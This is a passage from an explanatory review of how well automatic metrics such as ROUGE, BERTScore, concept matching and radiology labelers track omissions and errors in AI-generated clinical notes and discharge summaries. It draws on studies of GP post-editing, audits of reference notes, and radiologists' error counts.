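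Repeated phrases may be part of the reason. Some seven-word phrases appeared in up to 70% of the generated summaries, far more often than in the references. Long repeated phrases could include the conclusion, such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". A system that has learned this phrase will match many references, including some where the evidence on the treatment is good. Discharge notes have stock phrases too, and in two of the real treatment sections that Yalunin and colleagues printed, the patient leaves hospital in "a satisfactory condition".

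These texts were summaries of published research, and most of the raters were not clinicians, so the disagreement may be larger or smaller for patient records. *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025) examined summaries of several medical papers and again found limited agreement between automatic metrics and human judgements.

### Consultation notes corrected by GPs

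A rating is one number for a whole text, so it can't show whether the overlap score reflects missing facts or something else, such as style. In a 2022 study, Moramarco and colleagues got more detail by having GPs correct the notes.

The researchers used 57 mock consultations of about ten minutes each, acted out from case cards. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings. The researchers had trained ten versions of BART, a language model from 2019, on 130,000 real consultations, and these models wrote the part of the note that covers the patient's symptoms and history.

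Five GPs each worked through all 57 consultations. For each one, the GP listened to the recording and took notes, then received five candidate notes in random order. Four came from the models and one from the doctor who had held the consultation, but the researchers didn't tell the GPs that a person had written any of them.

The GP then edited each candidate until it was accurate and complete, while the researchers timed the editing. This method, known as post-editing, comes from machine translation. Afterwards, the GP listed every error as either an incorrect statement or an omission, and marked it as critical if it could lead to legal liability. Each GP spent about 30 hours on the task, and together they produced 1,425 corrected notes.

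Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021) had tried the method a year earlier with three doctors and three consultations, in *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing*. They chose editing time because it is simple to measure and because doctors have little reason to adopt a system if correcting its notes takes longer than writing their own. Editing was nearly always faster than writing, but the time it took varied between doctors. One spent 38 seconds on a note that took another two and a half minutes. A third was so frustrated with one draft that they replaced it with their own note.

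In the main study, the models' notes took an average of 136 seconds to correct and contained 6.6 omissions and 3.9 incorrect statements. The consulting doctors' notes took 97 seconds and contained 3.9 omissions and 1.3 incorrect statements. Despite having more omissions, the models' notes were longer, at 21.5 sentences against 16.9.

In their comments, the GPs described problems that word overlap would not reveal. One note listed no family history of bowel problems, then listed colon cancer in the patient's father. In 18 comments, GPs pointed out that a note recorded a symptom as fact when the doctor had mentioned it but the patient had not confirmed it.

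### Which errors the scores tracked

Moramarco and colleagues compared the GPs' error counts and editing times with 18 automatic metrics. They scored each note against three references, and each ROUGE entry below has two figures, one based on the average of the three scores and one on the highest. A higher figure means a closer link between better scores and fewer errors or, for note length, between longer notes and more errors.

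| | Correlation with omissions | Correlation with incorrect statements |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.66 and 0.69 | 0.37 and 0.42 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.31 and 0.38 | 0.61 and 0.75 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.56 and 0.65 | 0.38 and 0.51 |
| Number of sentences | 0.18 | 0.52 |

Recall tracked omissions fairly well, and precision tracked incorrect statements. This fits the formulas, since missing words lower recall and added words lower precision. The number of sentences was only weakly related to omissions, so recall gives developers information that length alone does not. ROUGE-1 F1, which many papers report, was no better than length at tracking incorrect statements.

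However, the results depended heavily on the reference. When the reference was the notes that the GP took while listening, the correlation between ROUGE-1 F1 and editing time was only 0.16. It rose to 0.33 using the consulting doctor's note as the reference, and to 0.63 using the GP's corrected version of the candidate.

The highest of these figures is partly circular, because ROUGE scored against the GP's corrected version in effect measures how much the GP typed. If a GP changes very little, the corrected version will closely resemble the candidate, so ROUGE will be high and the editing time short.

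A developer who tests a new model on old records has only the note that the treating doctor wrote at the time, not corrected versions of the model's notes. With that kind of reference, ROUGE-1 correlated less well with editing time than a count of the sentences in the generated note, which had a correlation of 0.41. METEOR did only slightly better than the sentence count. The best metric, with a correlation of 0.55, was Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. It uses no medical knowledge, but Moramarco and colleagues suggest that it did well because editing a note also consists of changing characters.

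The omission figures have the same weakness. When a GP found an omission, they typed the missing fact into the corrected note, which served as one of the three references. The study doesn't report omission figures for the consulting doctor's note alone, so 0.66 to 0.69 may be higher than a developer would see in practice.

### The number of omissions and their importance

*An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2023) also supports the link between recall and omissions. Annotators with a medical background listed the facts in each candidate and reference, then calculated the share of the reference's facts that the candidate omitted. The systems that wrote the candidates used designs from 2021 or earlier.

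Summaries with higher ROUGE-1 recall tended to omit less. The correlation between recall and omission rate was −0.60 for short sections of clinical notes, −0.74 for the conclusions of radiology reports and −0.84 for full consultation notes. The correlations for precision were much weaker, at +0.06 (the wrong direction), −0.30 and −0.46.

On a larger collection of more than 9,000 note sections, the correlation for recall fell to between 0.15 and 0.21. The earlier figure of 0.84 came from only 54 full consultation notes in the same collection. Annotators counted omissions in those notes by listing missing facts, but in the larger set they marked places in the text where a phrase was missing. Ben Abacha and colleagues say that the reference notes in their consultation data started as drafts from summarization models, which makes shared wording more likely. As with the GPs' corrected notes, this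 may have made the scores look more informative than they would be with references that doctors wrote from scratch.

Recall can help identify summaries that leave out a lot, at least when the systems make many errors. The models in the GPs' study omitted more than six facts per note. If a newer system omitted only one or two, recall would have much less to detect.

Even a perfect count of omissions would not show which summary is more dangerous. Suppose one summary of Ruth Ellery's hospital stay leaves out six minor details, such as her height and what she ate, and another leaves out only that the team stopped her ibuprofen. The second has fewer omissions, but she could end up back in hospital because of it.

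Neither study tested whether overlap scores correlate with critical omissions. The GPs marked which errors were critical, but Moramarco and colleagues published correlations only for the total counts. Ben Abacha and colleagues use the term "critical omissions" for any missing medical fact, however harmless, and also when the patient's age, gender or race is missing.

The training examples for the GPs suggest that overlap would do worse on critical errors. GPs were supposed to mark an error as critical if a note said that a patient opened their bowels 16 times a day when the true number was 6, or said "no blood in stool" when the patient had noticed streaks of blood. Leaving out "lives with wife and children" was not critical. But correcting 16 to 6 takes deleting one character, while restoring the missing phrase takes typing five words. Editing time, like ROUGE, depends mainly on how much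 text is different.

Some recent evidence does link overlap to safety. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) evaluated reports on cone-beam CT scans, which dentists use to examine teeth and jaws. BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated at 0.45 to 0.48 with clinicians' scores for medical safety. The correlations with coherence were almost the same (0.44 to 0.50), so the metrics may reflect a report's general quality more than its safety. The researchers consider overlap useful for comparing large numbers of reports, but still want experts to score safety and correctness.

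### Copied sentences and unsupported references

One way to prevent fabrications is to build summaries only from sentences copied from the record. *A Hybrid Hierarchical 1D-CNN-BiLSTM Framework for Extractive Summarization* (Bin Ather, Saif and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, based on SciBERT, a language model for scientific text. Because every sentence came from the source, its summaries scored perfectly on an automatic check of source support.

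On 500 hospital stays, the system had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.27, compared with 0.21 for copying the first three sentences of the record and 0.14 for an older method of choosing sentences. A developer comparing these scores would pick the new system, but another automatic check estimated that its summaries omitted 85% of clinical findings. Human annotators who reviewed ten of the summaries judged that they omitted 21% of clinically important findings.

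The estimates of 85% and 21% are too far apart to show how much the system leaves out, and no clinical experts validated either one. The researchers also did not measure omissions for the two simpler methods, so it is unclear whether the method with the highest ROUGE score also omitted the least. The results do show that copying from the record prevents invented sentences but does not make a summary complete.

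The same system scored 0.66 on medical research papers. The reference summaries for those papers were made of sentences copied from the papers, so every word matched whenever the system chose the right sentence. Doctors' summaries of hospital stays rarely repeat the notes word for word, so a system that copies sentences will score lower against them even if it chooses well.

Doctors' discharge summaries may also contain facts that a model cannot find. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, gave two models from 2024, Llama 3.3 and Med42-v2, the notes from 200 hospital stays. A third model then checked each fact in the resulting summaries and in the doctors' summaries against the notes. It found support for 18.8% of the facts in the doctors' summaries and about 65% of those in the models' summaries.

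The researchers measured the models' agreement with the doctors separately for facts supported by the patient's notes and for unsupported facts. For both models, ROUGE-L and BLEU were more closely related to agreement on unsupported facts. No clinicians rated these summaries, and the checking model may have missed some support in the notes. But if the pattern holds, a model could get better at finding the important facts in a patient's record with little effect on its overlap score.

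## Errors and gaps in the reference summaries

A developer who uses an overlap score treats the clinician's summary as complete and correct. Suppose the doctor who wrote Ruth Ellery's 260-word reference summary forgot to mention that the team had stopped her ibuprofen. A candidate summary identical to the reference scores 1.00 on ROUGE-1. Adding "Ibuprofen stopped permanently because of ulcer" lowers the score to 0.99. Recall is 1.00 in both cases, so it gives no credit for the added fact either, even though that fact could keep Ruth out of hospital.

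A mistake in the reference can also lower the score of a correct summary. If the doctor accidentally wrote "ibuprofen continued", a summary with the correct "ibuprofen stopped" matches fewer of the reference's words than one that repeats the mistake.

### An audit of two public collections

Researchers often test note-writing software on two public collections of consultations, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, which pair each transcript with a reference note. PriMock57 contains the 57 mock consultations that Moramarco and colleagues used in their study with GPs.

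Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used language models to check 53 PriMock57 notes and 45 ACI-Bench notes against their transcripts. One model read each transcript and listed the facts that a complete note should contain, and further model checks tested the list. An auditor model, instructed to accept valid paraphrases, then compared the clinician's note with the transcript. It marked discrepancies as material if they "could change patient understanding or management".

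All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, and missing facts were the most common kind.

| Material discrepancies | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 310 | 185 |
| Error | 139 | 57 |
| Statement without support in the transcript | 60 | 42 |
| Uncertain statement made definite | 57 | 36 |
| Average per note, all kinds | 10.7 | 7.1 |

In one case, the doctor told the patient "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a bruise as a definite diagnosis.

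Fox and colleagues point out that the 100% figure comes from a single model applying strict rules, that PriMock57's notes are short by design, and that a concise note can legitimately leave out facts from the transcript. In a test on other consultations, the model's lists included 646 of the 650 facts that human authors had listed, but the model listed about 42 facts per consultation, compared with 24 for the human authors. The researchers then narrowed the lists to core facts, which left about 25 per consultation for PriMock57 and 29 for ACI-Bench.

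The PriMock57 notes had 1,030 discrepancies, including minor ones. Of these, 345 were critical under a written rubric, meaning that they could plausibly change care or create a safety risk. That share may be too high, because the rubric made models grade more severely. On a different set of items, one model graded 64% as critical with the rubric and 51% without it.

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, a company that builds commercial evaluation software, so they have an interest in showing that the usual references are unreliable. They published every discrepancy with a quotation as evidence, so others can check the audit. The GPs who corrected the PriMock57 doctors' notes also found gaps, though fewer per note.

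Human reviewers have found similar problems in real discharge summaries. For *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents*, two reviewers compared each of 90 summaries with the patient's chart. Medication changes were inaccurate in 23 of the 78 summaries where reviewers could assess them, and the discharge medication list was inaccurate in 30 of 84. The writers were in their first two months as residents, so experienced doctors may do better. A 2007 review that Adams and colleagues cite found that the share of summaries missing discharge medications ranged from 2% to 40% across studies, and the share missing follow-up plans ranged from 2% to 43%.

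### Candidates more complete than the reference

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), GPT-4 probably lost points for being more complete than the plain-language summaries that hospital doctors wrote for patients. Two senior medical students identified the key facts in each patient's brief hospital course and checked which ones each summary included. In about half of their ratings, the doctor's summary missed more than three key facts, while GPT-4, given no examples, typically missed one.

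Yet GPT-4 had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.38, below the 0.41 of a Llama 2 model that was trained on 100 of the doctors' summaries and missed nearly four key facts per summary. The references probably explain only part of this mismatch. The ROUGE scores came from 100 patients and the students' ratings from 20. GPT-4 also wrote about twice as many words as Llama 2, which lowers precision whether or not the extra facts matter.

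*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares an AI scribe's draft with the transcript and adds what is missing. They tested it on 45 rehabilitation sessions at one site, using the therapists' notes as references. Recall rose for every model, but average F1 fell from 26.8% to 25.4% because most of the added facts were not in the therapists' notes. A language model found support in the transcript for 75% of the 4,703 additions. The other 25% may include both fabrications and true statements that the model failed to confirm.

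This F1 score compared individual factual claims, not words. Even a scoring program that recognizes every paraphrase will penalize a summary for including a true fact that the reference omits.

### How hospital doctors select and write

Even an accurate reference summary can differ greatly from the notes it summarizes. In the Columbia records, Adams and colleagues found that the notes for an average stay mentioned 265 different conditions, drugs, procedures and lab results, while the doctor's summary mentioned 26. Doctors write the notes day by day, but they organize most summaries by medical problem. They often copy a summary's opening from an earlier note and rewrite the rest. Of the word sequences that the summaries shared with the notes, 64% were one word long and 25% were two words long.

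Adams and colleagues also showed how much this style affects the score. They rebuilt each reference summary by replacing every sentence with a close match, taken either from the patient's own notes or from other patients' summaries. The version built from the patient's own notes had a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.52, while the version built from other patients' summaries had 0.58. Their ROUGE-2 scores were nearly equal, at 0.31 and 0.29.

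No real system could use either method, because both require looking at the reference first. But the result means a model can gain a lot of overlap by learning the usual wording of discharge summaries, even if it gets the patient's details wrong.

### Facts from outside the notes

Doctors also have information that the software is not given. The Columbia dataset contains admission, progress and consultation notes, but no nursing notes, radiology reports or records of earlier visits. If a doctor's summary mentions a scan result that appears only in the radiology report, a model working from the dataset can include it only by guessing.

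*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) found that only 60% of the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests in doctors' summaries appeared in the available notes in MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) explain in *VeriFact* that MIMIC-III has notes from intensive care but not from other wards or outpatient clinics. The doctors could read the missing notes and talk to the patient and the rest of the team.

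Ando, Okumura and colleagues (2022) traced the contents of 24 discharge summaries from five hospitals in Japan in *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?* About 39% of the content came from outside the inpatient record. Medical professionals attributed 43% of this outside material to the patient's past records and 18% to referral letters. Another 11% came from no document and was probably the doctor's memory or reasoning. The share missing from the inpatient record was higher for statements of diagnosis, at 53%. Outside material ranged from 23% to 60% across the hospitals, so a developer can't assume that one hospital's figure applies to another.

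When a reference note contains facts that are missing from an AI scribe's transcript, they often come from what the clinician saw. In the rehabilitation study, 475 of the 862 claims in the therapists' notes had no support in the transcript. Many concerned how the patient walked or how much help they needed, which therapists observe but rarely say aloud. Scoring a scribe against these notes penalizes it for omitting facts that were never in the recording.

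Training on these references can teach a model to invent facts. In the study of summaries for patients, Llama 2 produced an average of 2.6 unsupported or wrong facts per summary after training on 100 unedited summaries written by doctors. When the researchers removed everything that the brief hospital course did not support before training, the average fell to 1.55, and the number of missing key facts hardly changed. The researchers stress that the doctors' unsupported statements were usually not errors.

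### Short references and faulty references

Clinicians are supposed to leave things out of a summary. Ruth's GP doesn't need every blood pressure reading, and a long summary can make the drug change hard to find. When 21 family physicians in the Canadian study rated summaries about their own patients, they judged the account of the hospital stay excessive in 10 of 65 cases and inadequate in 6. They judged the plans for further tests insufficient in 18 of the 65 cases.

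Length was a poor guide to completeness. The study's reviewers found significant omissions in 7 of the 53 shorter summaries and 9 of the 37 longer ones.

In the rehabilitation sessions, the program added 22 to 50 claims per note, depending on the model, and recovered only about one that the therapist had recorded. Most of the additions may have been true but not worth the next therapist's time. If so, the fall in F1 partly reflected a real flaw in the notes.

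The same reasoning applies to many of the gaps in the PriMock57 audit. Of the 1,030 discrepancies, 185 had no plausible clinical consequence, and 500 weakened the note as a record but were unlikely to change what happened next. But that reasoning hardly justifies a missing allergy or a wrong dose. An overlap score can't distinguish facts the doctor chose to leave out from facts the doctor forgot, because both are missing from the reference.

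### Using several references

One remedy is to ask several clinicians to summarize the same record, so that a candidate summary's score doesn't depend on one person's wording and choices. When Moramarco and colleagues compared each candidate note with three references and kept the highest score, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and editing time was 0.55, up from 0.33 with the consulting doctor's note alone. The increase overstates the benefit of using several clinicians, because one of the three references was the GP's corrected version of the candidate.

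Taking the highest score can also make omissions less likely to lower a summary's score. Suppose three doctors were each as likely to leave out the reason for a medication change as the new doctors in the Canadian study, about one time in six. If their omissions were independent, at least one of them would leave it out for about 40% of patients. A candidate summary without the reason could then match that doctor's summary and lose no points for the omission. Averaging the three scores reduces this problem but lowers the score of a good summary that doesn't resemble all three.

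Extra references also take a lot of time to produce. At 240 words a minute, a doctor would need about 50 minutes to read the notes for an average Columbia stay. Two more references for each of 100 patients would take over 160 hours of reading, plus the time to write them.

### Repairing the references

Discarding the faulty references instead would leave a developer with very little data. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) reports that almost every hospital-course reference has some unsupported content.

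*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* describes a model that rewrites reference sentences the notes don't support. To train it, the researchers deliberately corrupted supported sentences and had the model restore them using the notes. In one example, the model removed two cough medicines that it could not find in the notes, kept the cough, and added that the patient had been on a breathing-support machine. Human evaluators judged summarization models trained on the revised references to be more faithful and informative.

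The researchers designed this method for training data, and it has a drawback for scoring. Removing the cough medicines from the reference is fair to a model that had no way to know about them, but the patient may well have taken them, so the reference may lose a true fact.

Fox and colleagues also used a model to restore missing facts. It made an average of about 19 edits per PriMock57 note and 16 per ACI-Bench note, and 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check afterwards. The researchers used the repaired notes to test AI judges. A developer who scores candidates against such notes is relying on a model's output to define what a note should contain.

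Correcting reference summaries by hand is slow, even for short texts. In the study of summaries for patients, each medical student spent 30 hours marking unsupported facts in 100 summaries, and the students needed another 6 hours to resolve their disagreements. They compared each summary with the brief hospital course, which averaged 552 words, rather than with the full record.

### Scoring against the source record

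Reviewers can also check the candidate summary against the patient's notes or the transcript instead of the reference. If the candidate mentions a penicillin allergy that the doctor forgot to include in the reference, reviewers then count that statement as true.

Chung and colleagues had 25 clinicians spend 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 hospital stays, with three clinicians judging each statement. For short factual claims, the clinicians agreed with each other 88.5% of the time on AI-written summaries and 73.3% on doctor-written ones. Most disagreements involved statements that at least one clinician considered unsupported or absent from the notes.

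The researchers also built a program, VeriFact, that finds relevant passages in the record and uses a language model to judge whether they support each statement. On sentences from AI-written summaries, its best version agreed with the clinicians' final verdict 92.7% of the time. But VeriFact assumes that the record is correct, so it may accept an old error copied from note to note. It also checks only what the summary contains, so it cannot detect omissions.

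Scoring notes by how well the transcript supports them can be unfair to doctors, who add their own knowledge. In *FactsR*, clinicians' notes scored 0.922 out of 1 on this measure, although the same notes were the standard for completeness.

Some researchers use both the reference and the original conversation. Ben Abacha and colleagues let their annotators see both, so they could recognize when a summary added correct information that the reference lacked. Hossain and colleagues had five language models sort the therapists' claims by whether the transcript supported them, which separates information a scribe model omitted from information that was not in the transcript. One scribe model's drafts contained 64% of the supported claims and 17% of the unsupported ones.

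Someone has to decide what belongs in the summary before omissions can be found using only the record. A program could check whether a candidate summary mentions each of the 265 items in an average Columbia stay, but most of those items should not be in the summary.

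## Scores that compare meaning or medical concepts

Several automatic scores try to compare the meaning of two texts, or the medical facts in them, instead of their exact words. Most of these still use a reference summary, so a fact the doctor forgot to include in it earns no credit. Others compare the candidate summary with the source record.

### Word vectors

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors, and a word's vector also depends on the words around it. BERTScore compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

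For each word in the reference, the program finds the most similar word in the candidate, then averages these similarities to get the recall. It does the same for each word in the candidate to get the precision, and combines the two into an F1 score, as ROUGE does.

*Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", which could get a high BERTScore although they share only the word "no". In the warfarin example, Candidate C would get some credit for writing "discontinued" instead of "stopped".

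According to the same review, BERTScore may reward plausible but incorrect statements. "Continued" and "stopped" both often follow the name of a drug, so their vectors may be similar even though their meanings are opposite. In its basic form, BERTScore also gives every word equal weight, as ROUGE does, so one wrong word barely lowers the score of a long summary. In the study where GPs corrected consultation notes, BERTScore did no better than counting character changes.

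### Medical concepts

A score can also ignore ordinary words and compare only medical terms. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) is a large vocabulary that gives each medical concept a code, so "AF" and "atrial fibrillation" can share one. MEDCON, a score for clinical notes, uses these codes. A program finds the medical terms in both texts, converts them to codes and calculates F1 from the two sets.

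In 2023, Adams and colleagues found that requiring identical codes was too strict because the UMLS is so large. They labeled 1,000 pairs of terms by hand to train a program that recognizes synonyms. Ceftriaxone and its brand name, Rocephin, count as the same concept, while ceftriaxone and "antibiotics" are only related.

The reference summary in the warfarin example includes two diagnoses (atrial fibrillation and gastrointestinal bleeding) and two drugs (warfarin and apixaban). The table is based on a hypothetical program that counts only diagnoses and drugs and recognizes every abbreviation.

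| Candidate | Concept F1 | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: warfarin sentence missing | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| B: "days" for "weeks" | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| C: complete, reworded | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| D: complete, with allergy added | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| "Warfarin continued" for "Warfarin stopped" | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Warfarin and apixaban swapped | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This works much better for Candidates A and C. The complete, reworded summary now gets full marks, and the one without the warfarin sentence comes last. But three dangerous summaries also get full marks, including the one that tells the GP to continue warfarin.

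The set contains "warfarin" and "bleeding", but not what the team did about them, because the program discards "stopped", which is neither a diagnosis nor a drug. Even if "stopped" had its own code, the set wouldn't link it to a particular drug, so the summary with the drug names swapped would keep its perfect score.

Concept matching can even miss the omission in Candidate A if the summary is longer. Many hospital summaries open with a line such as "74-year-old on warfarin, admitted with gastrointestinal bleeding". Because each concept appears in the set only once, a candidate that keeps this line can omit the later sentence about stopping warfarin without lowering its score.

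A better program would store each drug with its status, such as "warfarin: stopped" and "apixaban: start in two weeks". A summary that said "warfarin continued" would then match three of the four items and score 0.75, and one that swapped the drugs would score 0.50. The program would have to recognize every way a doctor might record a change, including "held", "paused" and "switched to".

### Findings in radiology reports

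Researchers have gone furthest with this idea in chest X-ray reports, which cover a limited range of findings. The CheXpert labeler program uses rules to record whether a report describes each of 14 observations, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), as present. CheXbert does the same with a language model. A developer can label the candidate and the reference, then calculate F1 by comparing the two sets of labels.

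RadGraph extracts more detail than CheXbert by identifying findings, body parts and the relations between them. Its F1 score measures how many of these the two reports share. If the candidate report describes fluid in the right lung instead of the left, some RadGraph items no longer match, while the CheXbert labels stay the same.

*Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where labeling findings as present or absent works better than measuring word overlap. The radiologist's summary reports a pneumothorax and fluid around both lungs. A candidate summary that says there is no pneumothorax scores 0.77 on ROUGE-L, while a correct but reworded candidate scores 0.44. The labeler marks the pneumothorax as absent in the first candidate and present in the second, so only the second matches the radiologist's summary.

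### Training on facts instead of words

Zhang and colleagues used these labels to train a model as well as to score it. The model wrote the short conclusion of a chest X-ray report from the radiologist's longer description. They had about 131,000 reports from Stanford and 140,000 from Rhode Island Hospital.

They first trained the model in the standard way, by making the radiologists' wording more likely. Then they continued with reinforcement learning, using this reward:

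Reward = λ1 × ROUGE-L + λ2 × factual accuracy

Factual accuracy is the share of findings that have the same label in the candidate and the reference. The weights λ1 and λ2 balance word overlap and factual accuracy, and either can be zero. Training still used the standard objective as well, to keep the text readable.

For the final evaluation, the researchers used factual F1 instead of accuracy because a model that always reports a rare disease as absent is usually right but never detects the disease. They calculated F1 for each finding over the whole test set and averaged the results.

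| Training | Stanford ROUGE-L | Stanford factual F1 | Rhode Island ROUGE-L | Rhode Island factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| ROUGE reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| Factual reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

The ROUGE reward alone produced most of the gain in factual F1, which surprised the researchers. This is good evidence that training on word overlap can make summaries more accurate, at least when the starting model is poor. In one Stanford set, the stock phrase "no significant interval change" made up 34% of the standard model's summaries, compared with 17% of the radiologists'. That phrase shares few words with a reference that names specific findings, so the ROUGE reward probably discouraged it.

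The factual reward added another two to three points of factual F1 but gave lower ROUGE-L scores than the ROUGE reward. A developer who chose among these models by ROUGE-L would have rejected the one with the best factual score at both hospitals.

The reward and the final score came from the same labeler, so the model may partly have learned to produce text that the labeler scores highly. In a separate check on 50 Stanford reports, two radiologists judged the model trained with both rewards more correct and complete than the standard model in 31% of comparisons, less so in 14%, and equal in the rest. They did not compare it with the model trained on ROUGE alone, so it is unclear whether a radiologist would notice the extra benefit of the factual reward.

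Zhang and colleagues mainly measured whether a summary wrongly stated that a disease was present or absent, so a summary that gets the size of a finding wrong could still have a perfect factual score.

### Comparisons with radiologists' error counts

In 2023, a group at Harvard compared several of these scores with radiologists' judgements. According to Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?*, the scores missed or misinterpreted some clinical errors, including significant ones. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* reports that RadGraph F1 was the individual score closest to the radiologists' judgements. RadCliQ, which combines RadGraph with BLEU, BERTScore and CheXbert, was even closer.

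The researchers published the error counts as ReXVal, which covers 50 chest X-rays, each with the radiologist's report and four candidate reports. The candidates were real reports on other patients, chosen because they scored highly on one of four automatic metrics. Six radiologists counted the errors in every candidate.

Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, used ReXVal to check how often each score correctly identifies the better of two reports on the same X-ray. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

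| Score | Fewer false findings | Fewer omissions |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 42% | 49% |
| ROUGE-L | 46% | 52% |
| BERTScore | 56% | 55% |
| CheXbert F1 | 56% | 64% |
| RadGraph F1 | 67% | 50% |

Of these results, only RadGraph's on false findings and CheXbert's on omissions are clearly better than chance. A developer who used only RadGraph would learn something about false findings but almost nothing about omissions.

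*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) used the same error counts and got much better results for word overlap. ROUGE-L had correlations of 0.54 to 0.67 with the number of significant errors, higher than BERTScore's for all four types of candidate. But these correlations were calculated across different patients, and Schwartz and colleagues found that report length alone had a correlation of 0.55 with the number of errors. Longer reports have more room for errors and are harder to match word for word, so a score can correlate with errors mostly because both depend on length. Comparing reports on the same X-ray is closer to what a developer does when choosing between two models.

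ReXVal's candidates are also unusual because no AI system wrote them. For *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), radiologists marked errors in 624 AI-written reports, three for each of 208 references. Among reports with the same reference, higher CheXbert scores went with fewer significant omissions (correlation strength 0.50). But across all the reports, higher CheXbert scores went with a slightly higher total number of significant errors.

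Even the three best scores had no clear link with the radiologists' counts of findings with the wrong location or severity. These errors resemble a wrong dose in a discharge summary.

Other comparisons give different rankings. In *RadOT-Eval* (2026), CheXbert had a correlation of 0.41 with clinically significant errors on 100 pairs of reports, compared with 0.20 for BERTScore, 0.16 for RadGraph, and 0.10 for BLEU-4. *ReXamine-Global* (2024) compared six hospitals in different countries and found that BERTScore's correlation with expert scores ranged from −0.28 to 0.17. A score that works at one hospital may therefore be unreliable at another.

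Most of these scores also give every finding equal weight. Baharoon and colleagues designed CRIMSON to give an urgent finding a weight of 1, a less urgent one that still affects treatment 0.5, a minor one 0.25, and an expected change such as age-related wear 0. They tested it on 30 difficult cases in which three radiologists had agreed how to rank the reports. CheXbert ranked the reports correctly in 8 cases, BERTScore in 6, RadGraph in 5, BLEU in 4 and ROUGE-L in 2. CRIMSON ranked them correctly in all 30, but its designers also built the test.

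### Checking a summary against the source record

Entailment scores use a model to estimate whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. If the notes record that the team stopped warfarin, the model should label "the patient remains on warfarin" a contradiction. It should label a statement about a normal colonoscopy that isn't in the notes as neither. Entailment scores can therefore detect errors that concept matching misses.

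To compute a question-answering score, a model writes questions about one text and answers them from both texts. If the summary says the patient takes apixaban, the model might write a question about which anticoagulant the patient takes, then answer it from the notes. A different answer, or none, suggests a mistake in the summary.

*uMedSum* (Nagar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of score without a reference summary, and also used ROUGE and BERTScore with one. Whether a score uses a reference depends on how a developer applies it, since the same program can often compare a summary with either a reference summary or the source notes. Adams and colleagues, for example, used BERTScore to compare summaries with the patient's notes.

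### Hospital summaries for patients with HIV

Adams and colleagues tested several scores that check a summary against its source, using summaries of hospital stays for patients with HIV, who often have several other conditions. Six clinicians checked 29 summaries generated by a 2020 language model trained on data from 82,000 stays.

The clinicians found a mistake in 18% of the roughly 786 items that the researchers had highlighted. They found incorrect details in 11%, unsupported content in 4% and missing details in 3%. They rated 57% of the incorrect details and 37% of the missing details as critical.

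For each of the 245 sentences, the researchers calculated the share of highlighted items that contained a mistake. They then measured how closely each automatic score followed this error rate. The table shows the result for the best version of each score, and higher figures mean closer agreement.

| Score | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ReDRESS | How much a model has to revise the sentence to fit the notes | 0.32 |
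| FactScore | How likely it is that the notes support the sentence | 0.44 |
| Entailment | Whether the sentence follows from the notes | 0.45 |
| Copied words | Share of the sentence's words that come from the notes | 0.46 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of word vectors in the sentence and the notes | 0.48 |
| CTC | How many words a model identifies as invented | 0.51 |
| BARTScore | How probable the sentence is to a language model that has read the notes | 0.54 |
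| Distilled score | A model's imitation of several other scores combined | 0.56 |

Counting copied words worked about as well as entailment because the model copied heavily and the sentences it copied were usually correct. Newer models tend to rephrase more, so these correlations may overstate how well the scores work for them. In the quarter of sentences with the least copying, the standard version of BARTScore had a correlation of only 0.30, while versions trained on clinical text reached 0.42 and 0.43.

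All the scores did poorly on missing details. The share of copied words had a correlation of 0.39 with unsupported content and 0.25 with incorrect details, but only 0.02 with missing ones. The study had only about 27 missing details, so the exact figures for omissions are uncertain.

The scores generally worked best when the researchers used only one or two closely matching sentences from the notes. With the full record, the results varied widely, and one score had a correlation of −0.17. But a program that checks only the sentences matching the summary will miss a drug change that the summary leaves out.

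### Why support from the source does not reveal omissions

The simplest source check divides the number of supported statements in a summary by the total number. Candidate A makes three statements: the patient came in with atrial fibrillation, should start apixaban in two weeks, and needs to see a cardiologist. The notes support all three, so it scores 3/3, or 1.00. Adding the missing sentence about warfarin would make the score 4/4, which is still 1.00.

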